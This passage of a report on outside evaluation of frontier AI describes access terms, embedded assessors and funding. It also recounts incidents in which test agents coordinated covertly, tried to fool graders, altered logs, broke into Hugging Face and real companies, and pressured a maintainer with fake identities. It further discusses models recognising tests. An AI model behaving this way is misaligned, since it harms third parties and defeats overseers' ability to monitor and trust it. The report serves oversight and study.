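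White-box access lets researchers look for the mechanism behind a behaviour, as Wang and colleagues did when they found a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o. It also lets them compare two models' parameters to see whether one was built from the other. But a finished model's parameters don't reveal what its developer trained it on. Open-weight models give everyone white-box access without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement", while the evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were partnerships.

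To trace a harmful capability to its origin, researchers need training records, such as the data, saved checkpoints and notes on what the developer changed during training. They can look for the checkpoint at which the capability first appears and see what data the model had just been trained on. They can also search the data for another model's outputs, a possible sign of distillation. To confirm a cause, they would have to retrain the model without the suspected data.

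Interviews with staff can reveal facts that nobody wrote down. An engineer may remember why the team kept a risky dataset, or know that another department is running an unmonitored copy of the model. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots". Staff also forget things and protect themselves, so an evaluator has to check what they say against the records.

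### What 300 clean runs can show

Black-box tests are poor at ruling out rare failures. Suppose that a tester runs a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. If it misbehaves at a true rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

This value, close to 1%, is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the model misbehaves in less than 1% of uses. But a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses, and a popular chatbot reaches a million uses very quickly.

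| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that misbehaves once in every 1,000 uses would pass the 300-run test 74% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the test inputs are a fair sample of real use, which they rarely are. Testers tend to write short, tidy tasks, while customers paste in long documents and leave agents running for days. GPT-4o gave poisonous fish recipes only when a user mentioned a fishing trip, so 300 questions about other things would not have revealed the problem. Attackers also search for an input that works rather than sending a random sample.

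A model that recognises tests breaks the assumption even if the inputs look realistic. Suppose it can tell that 270 of the 300 runs are tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the other 30 runs are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. If it recognises every test, extra runs don't help. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised.

More access helps a little when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Its raw reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the task looks like a test, though a model could detect this without writing it down. Researchers with white-box access can look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. Records of ordinary use avoid the problem more directly, because nobody was testing the model at the time, but they are full of customers' data, which companies have good reason to protect.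 Records of how a company's own staff use its models are easier to share.

### Who approves the report

An evaluator may see a great deal and still not be free to publish it. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR was honest to disclose this, but readers can't tell whether the approval requirement changed the report. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

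An evaluator can at least refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

METR has had more freedom when reviewing Anthropic's reports on its models' risks. For the first review, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and obtained further unpublished evidence, some of it in conversation. It concluded that withholding the redacted passages from the public was justified on balance.

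Anthropic's February 2026 report relied on internal tests, monitoring and a survey of how its staff used its models, and gave only summaries of the results. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not check whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details. An outside review can therefore be favourable without endorsing the company's decisions about what to withhold.

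Access was already widening before the companies let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an exercise to assess the risks of the AI agents they use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the exercise involved more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations.

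### METR inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. These embedded evaluators are supposed to have close to the same access as an employee.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to the French technology site Clubic, six METR staff got desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk evaluators. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment.

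Anthropic does not normally give outside evaluators access to some information, including customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and the architecture of its models. It worries that architectural details could leak, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding them could matter for safety, because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read.

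METR may publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. In return, the six METR staff doing the analysis are bound by confidentiality agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

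METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels. At the lowest, an evaluator investigates a specific question with whatever access Anthropic gives it and needs the company's permission to publish. SecureBio is at this level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish freely, apart from the same redactions that apply to METR. New partners get less access until they have shown that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

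Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison counts against Anthropic. Large banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades, while METR has six people to read a company's internal documents and design their own tests. He expects them to miss a lot, and he is probably right, but METR can at least choose what to read first. A bank's regulator also has legal powers, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave.

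### Four assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements setting the terms on which Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that contain much of the detail.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI will provide unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of changes made during training and behaviour flagged by its monitoring. With these, Apollo can investigate where a bad tendency came from as well as whether it exists. For the third claim, Apollo will look at what models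 did in real work rather than in artificial tests.

METR examines a single reinforcement learning run, using checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

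Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site study of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by a route the designers didn't intend). Transluce can't publicly share its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.

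Goodfire's analysis is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. Goodfire will also publish findings as it goes, but thezvi thinks the arrangement looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The work may well make the models safer, but it's less useful as a check on the company because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Critics quickly pointed out that none of this was the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that nobody could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the teams too. (The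 magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

Apollo's terms can be set beside METR's at Anthropic, since each involves a team of six.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models subverting their developers |
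| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | OpenAI approves the staff, and assessors may ask for others |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legal exchanges and usually model architecture | Information it can't provide for technical reasons, or withholds for security or to protect intellectual property |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
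| What the evaluator may say about redactions | That they are excessive | How they affect its conclusions |

METR can look at nearly anything at Anthropic except items on an exclusion list, while Apollo can look only at what its agreement covers. The difference matters most when an evaluator finds something unexpected. If Apollo found signs that OpenAI had ignored one of its own safety rules, it might need access outside the agreement to investigate. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

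Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from the publication of an employee's mistaken remark, but it also lets the company delay accurate findings that would embarrass it.

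OpenAI's arrangement brings in four organisations with different skills, so one may catch another's mistake. Its terms are also better than those for METR's June report, which needed OpenAI's approval.

OpenAI had set out its general approach in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense when an assessor finds a weakness that criminals could use, but less so when the assessor finds that a company's tests are poor. A delay with no fixed end would in effect let the company block publication.

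### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told verbally he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, and that he was given no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a similar account from Balesni, who said OpenAI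 told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies doing.

OpenAI rejects their account. Its research leaders wrote in a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and mentioned a serious breach of trust beyond what the three had described, but didn't say what it was.

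*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a passage saying that people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say they coordinated their outside communications with board members and senior executives. Both accounts involve contact with outsiders, which therefore seems to have played some part in the dismissals. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was why OpenAI dismissed them. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing what was shared and what the policies allowed.

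The dismissals may make interviews less useful, whichever side is right. An employee deciding whether to tell an assessor something awkward now knows that two people who worked closely with outside evaluators lost their jobs and say they were told this was why. Clear written rules on what staff may discuss would help, and would also protect the company.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it hasn't stopped working with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, ran the test and found several new weaknesses. METR's November agreement followed, though Balesni and his former colleagues regard the terms of that whole programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

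### Minimum conditions for an outside evaluation

Embedding has no agreed standard, as OpenAI says, but there is one for outside evaluations in general. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR, wrote it and named it AEF-1. Adan and colleagues summarise its minimum conditions as access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency about methods.

The access condition requires that evaluators can at least ask the model whatever they like, and ideally that they can also examine its internals. The resources must include enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. Analytic autonomy means that evaluators decide the scope, choose the methods and control how they present the results. Transparency about methods lets readers judge what conclusions the results can support.

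METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems to come close to meeting these conditions. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had better access than the minimum but not enough autonomy, because OpenAI had the final say over the published text. Transluce's six-week project is harder to judge, because six weeks may be plenty for reviewing one set of tests, but Transluce can't publish all the results.

In the autumn of 2026 the Forum also published an open letter about embedding. The Greek business site Newmoney reports that the Forum asked for transparency, protection of evaluators against retaliation, and access comparable to that of employees with elevated privileges. That is more than ordinary employee access, since most people at a large company can't open its most sensitive systems. The Forum added that outside evaluation isn't enough on its own and should be part of a wider system of checks. Evaluators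 would obviously benefit from these terms, but readers of their reports would want them too.

Some researchers worry about embedding even when the terms are good. Kalkar and colleagues argue that it can make it seem normal for evaluation to follow the developer's terms and mainly serve the developer's needs. An evaluator who depends on an invitation may also hesitate to write a report that could lead the developer to withdraw it.

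AEF-1 doesn't help researchers who are never invited. Adan and colleagues note that it is for assessing evaluations by people who already have enough access, and leaves open who can get that access.

### A safe harbour for uninvited researchers

A university researcher can test a public chatbot without asking anyone, but the most useful tests often break the terms of service. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it for that help, and the request looks the same as a criminal's in the company's monitoring. The company may close the account or threaten to sue.

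In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for such research. Its legal protection is a promise by companies not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and its technical protection keeps those people's accounts from being suspended. More than 100 researchers asked companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney for both protections in an open letter that March, according to Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*. They said that rules meant to stop abuse were also discouraging independent research.

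The proposal borrows from computer security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report flaws. In July 2026 the American cyber defence agency CISA and four allied authorities advised software suppliers to promise that good-faith research is authorised under anti-hacking laws. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies also advised suppliers to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and allow the widest possible scope for testing, since arbitrary limits hold back researchers but not attackers.

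Developers object to outside access mainly on grounds of security and trade secrets. Anthropic says that some information about its models would help malicious people, and that details of training and computing power are commercial secrets. The strength of these objections depends on the level of access. A researcher who only sends prompts to a public model sees only what a paying customer could see, so a safe harbour for black-box testing puts few trade secrets at risk. Disclosing training data or architecture carries more risk, because a rival could copy what it learned.

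The security objection is stronger, even for black-box tests. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, and a real researcher may find a way past a model's safeguards that anyone could use. Software suppliers can often fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, but a weakness in a model may take much longer to remove. A workable safe harbour would therefore need conditions, such as requiring researchers to report dangerous findings privately first and not to attack real people or systems. It could also protect the accounts of researchers who register their projects in advance, so that the company can tell their work from abuse.

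Established evaluators are also vulnerable. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target. That is a good reason to make the six METR staff work on Anthropic's equipment, but a weaker reason to decide which employees they may talk to.

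A promise not to sue also helps little if nobody reads the reports. CISA learned this shortly before it published its advice. A researcher at the security company GitGuardian had found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository, and nine of his emails about it went unanswered. The warning reached the agency through a journalist.

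## Outside investigations of incidents, and incidents caused by tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research.

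### How the attack spread

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

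Some of the benchmark's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

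The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended method. OpenAI's version had no such check. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments to try to fool this imaginary grader, and others ran experiments on the group's behalf that would probably ruin their own scores.

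On 9 July agents broke into a system run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and later used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. The main attack began the next day and involved about 700 agents. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined, although agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

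### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw reasoning. They could ask for more data, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free API credits.

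The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, so agents that used the board without attacking anyone could easily have been missing. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for use of the board. The team then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript where each was written, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. A sample of 100 can only just support that conclusion, because even if the team traced every message, the 95% upper confidence bound on the missing share would be 3%.

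Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, read most of the material. Sol left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, invented differences between two datasets, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR says it can't rule out that Sol deliberately misled it. These errors probably don't affect the message count, but the descriptions of the agents' goals depend more on Sol's judgement.

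OpenAI also decided what the team could investigate. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's response. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had wanted such investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

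OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text says so. METR also admits that, while editing, it kept in mind that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes.

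### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for METR's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

METR and OpenAI disagree first about motive. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scoring, and less by a wish to steal answers. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. METR's interpretation seems better supported, since agents that could already produce the hidden strings had little reason to steal them. But the 700 agents may not all have had the same goal, and METR's "seemed" is sensible given how much of the reading Sol did. The motive affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers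 wouldn't stop an agent that is trying to fool a grader.

METR and OpenAI also disagree about whether agents changed the logs. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had made the log show something other than what it did. These were small, obvious tests, though METR can't exclude subtler cases. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. They may be describing different logs or different runs. If METR is right, investigators can't take a transcript at face value, even though it is usually their main evidence.

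METR cites the benchmark makers' estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Those tasks should all be unsolved, but OpenAI found only 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. The estimate may be too high, or some models may have got a correct answer by an unintended route. OpenAI also reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

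### How the behaviour began

Outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI for an account of how this began. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI later searched the records of one training run that contributed to the main model and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. Training had also sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI thinks the agents had learned to collaborate through an official tool and then began doing so through other channels.

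This is plausible, but OpenAI was looking back at a single run and had no similar model trained without the suspected causes. Anthropic has come closer to making that comparison. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company trained a model on 80 real exercises in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree. The result supports cheating in training as a cause, but it doesn't show how much cheating is needed, because Anthropic chose only flawed exercises and another language model simulated the outcome of every action.

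Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to stop the behaviour early. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the shared software store. It rebuilt the store and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood why the board mattered. OpenAI didn't notice the next round until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

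### Tests left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The tests took place in environments run by Irregular, the commercial testing firm. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

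In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It considered that this might be the real internet but concluded that it wasn't. An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then realised that the target was real and stopped. This model was the newest of the three, but one case per model is too little evidence to show that newer models behave better.

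A review can also miss incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says that it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents, and that the same partner built all four tests.

Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its partner, and neither had verified that the machines were offline. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was unintentional and says the firm has fixed the problem. The firm also argued that a full test of hacking skills requires internet access, according to Johnson's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (2026). Meta appears to have had a similar case. It confirmed that its evaluator had misconfigured a test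 of a Muse Spark model, according to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026), though EDRM cautions readers about the sourcing.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it was describing them as both, and named two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later description fits the evidence better, because the open connection explains how the models reached real companies but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that they were real.

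### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The developers' hacking filters were off, and the institute had deliberately left the internet connected. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
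|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

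Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol, but the test assumes that the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Mythos 5 is generally more likely than Sol to do this.

AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The challenge was hard, and a mistake in some of the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. Nobody had told the agents not to act against people on the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

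### Duties of care in testing

These tests differed in how the models got online, but in all of them real people or companies became targets.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| First known attack | 9 July, on a Modal customer's system (Hugging Face followed on 11 July) | January | 25 July |
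| Tester found out | 19–20 July | July and August | 28 July |
| Tester told those affected | Hugging Face on 20 July | 27 July, for the first three incidents | GitHub before publication in August |

Testers first have to isolate the model, and somebody has to check the isolation before each test. Testers should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin. OpenAI now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet even indirectly, and puts two separate layers of network controls around them. Anthropic has asked every outside body that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to keep those models offline by default. AISI will require staff to justify internet access each time. Isolation makes tests less realistic, as Irregular's objection implies, but evaluators can build a copy of part of the internet, and the owners of real websites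 have not agreed to take part in tests.

AISI and Anthropic now also call for testers to check that tasks can be solved. Agents at OpenAI and AISI faced tasks that were impossible or looked it, and two of Anthropic's incidents began when a model couldn't reach its target. Anthropic also wants testers to write limits as instructions ("do not use the internet") instead of claims that may be false. Instructions probably help, since OpenAI found in early experiments that its standard product set-up, including its instructions, could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the agents in ExploitGym put enormous effort into getting round an instruction to use only the intended method.

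Monitoring works best while a test is running. AISI's general security system raised an alert three days after the first unsanctioned action, and the institute is now building monitors for the tests themselves. Anthropic has a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning to training and testing, and says its current system would have caught the July agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. Checking this estimate was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

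An alert is only useful if somebody acts on it. AISI stopped every run within an hour, while OpenAI's staff on 27 June saw the problem and let the run continue. For each test, a research centre should name one person who knows what the agents are supposed to do and can stop the test without asking permission. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive an alert may end an experiment, and teams are expected to pause the experiment if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also promised to settle who decides in such cases.

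The people affected need to hear about an incident quickly, because they may not know it happened. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in, and the earliest of those three incidents dated from April. Anthropic told them three days after finding the incidents, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. OpenAI's plan mentions notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but neither that plan nor the changes announced by Anthropic and AISI set a deadline.

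## Who pays for the research

Research on harmful capabilities needs salaries, computing power and access to models, and each may come from a different source. A foundation might pay a research centre's staff while the company they are studying lets them use its model for free. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says of outside evaluators that "the problem, as always, is money", because nobody has settled who should pay them.

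### A university, a non-profit and a company

#### Stanford's centre

Stanford CRFM lists four supporters: its parent institute HAI, Google, the McGovern Foundation and Schmidt Futures. It also thanks AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI for API credits, which let it use their models for free. It thanks Google and Together for computing power, and Microsoft for both credits and computing power. Other companies can contribute through HAI's corporate membership programme.

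The list gives no amounts, dates or conditions, so readers can't tell how much of the centre's funding came from Google. It was still online in May 2026 but is probably out of date. Schmidt Sciences, a newer philanthropy from the same family as Schmidt Futures, lists Liang under its AI2050 and AI Safety Science programmes, but CRFM doesn't mention Schmidt Sciences. That money may go to Liang's own research and not to the centre. The list also leaves out Open Athena, the non-profit that now does most of Marin's development.

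The credits matter because a framework like HELM sends each model thousands of questions. A centre without credits has to pay the companies it is testing or test fewer models.

#### METR

METR gets most of its income from donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

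METR names these donors but doesn't say how much each gave. Newmoney, citing CNBC, reports that METR secured commitments of about $71 million within six months, compared with $13.6 million in all of 2024. The commitments may cover several years, so METR's yearly income has probably grown by less than these figures suggest. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, METR's share of a $38 million Audacious Project award for a joint project with RAND was $17 million.

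METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* says gifts through its usual donation site are unrestricted, so those donors can't tie their money to a particular study.

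METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers and uses them for engineering and research as well as evaluations. The free credits for its Hugging Face investigation alone were worth roughly $400,000, about 3% of all the money it received in 2024. METR doesn't count credits as funding, but it would have to replace them if a developer withdrew them. Barnes named free access as a source of conflicting incentives.

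Money may no longer be METR's main constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. Hiring still depends partly on money, because AI companies compete for the same people and pay them very well.

#### Vals AI

Vals AI tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. According to Sacra's *Vals AI*, the company raised $5 million in April 2024 from investors including 8VC, Bloomberg Beta and Sequoia Capital. In August 2026 it raised another $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led that round.

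Vals's chief executive, Krishnan (2026), wrote in *Series A* that revenue had grown to eight times the 2025 total, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had cited Vals's results in their model cards. He didn't give a revenue figure or say what share came from developers whose models Vals ranks. Without that share, outsiders can't tell how much revenue Vals would lose by annoying a developer.

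According to a16z's *Investing in Vals*, Vals keeps its test questions private and limits the number of runs, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers. Its investors expect it to grow, which it can do by selling to businesses that want accurate rankings or to developers that want their models ranked favourably.

LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, has raised $250 million from investors in two rounds, about three and a half times the sum that METR's donors recently promised. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that the University of California's investment arm co-led the latest round, which followed a $100 million round in May 2025. Andreessen Horowitz took part in both.

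Investors seem less keen on safety testing. Panellists at an event held by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, said that industry demand for independent assurance was still weak and that venture capitalists were hesitant, according to its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. Unlike a ranking, which helps a customer choose a product, a safety test mostly benefits people who aren't customers.

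### Computing power and published research

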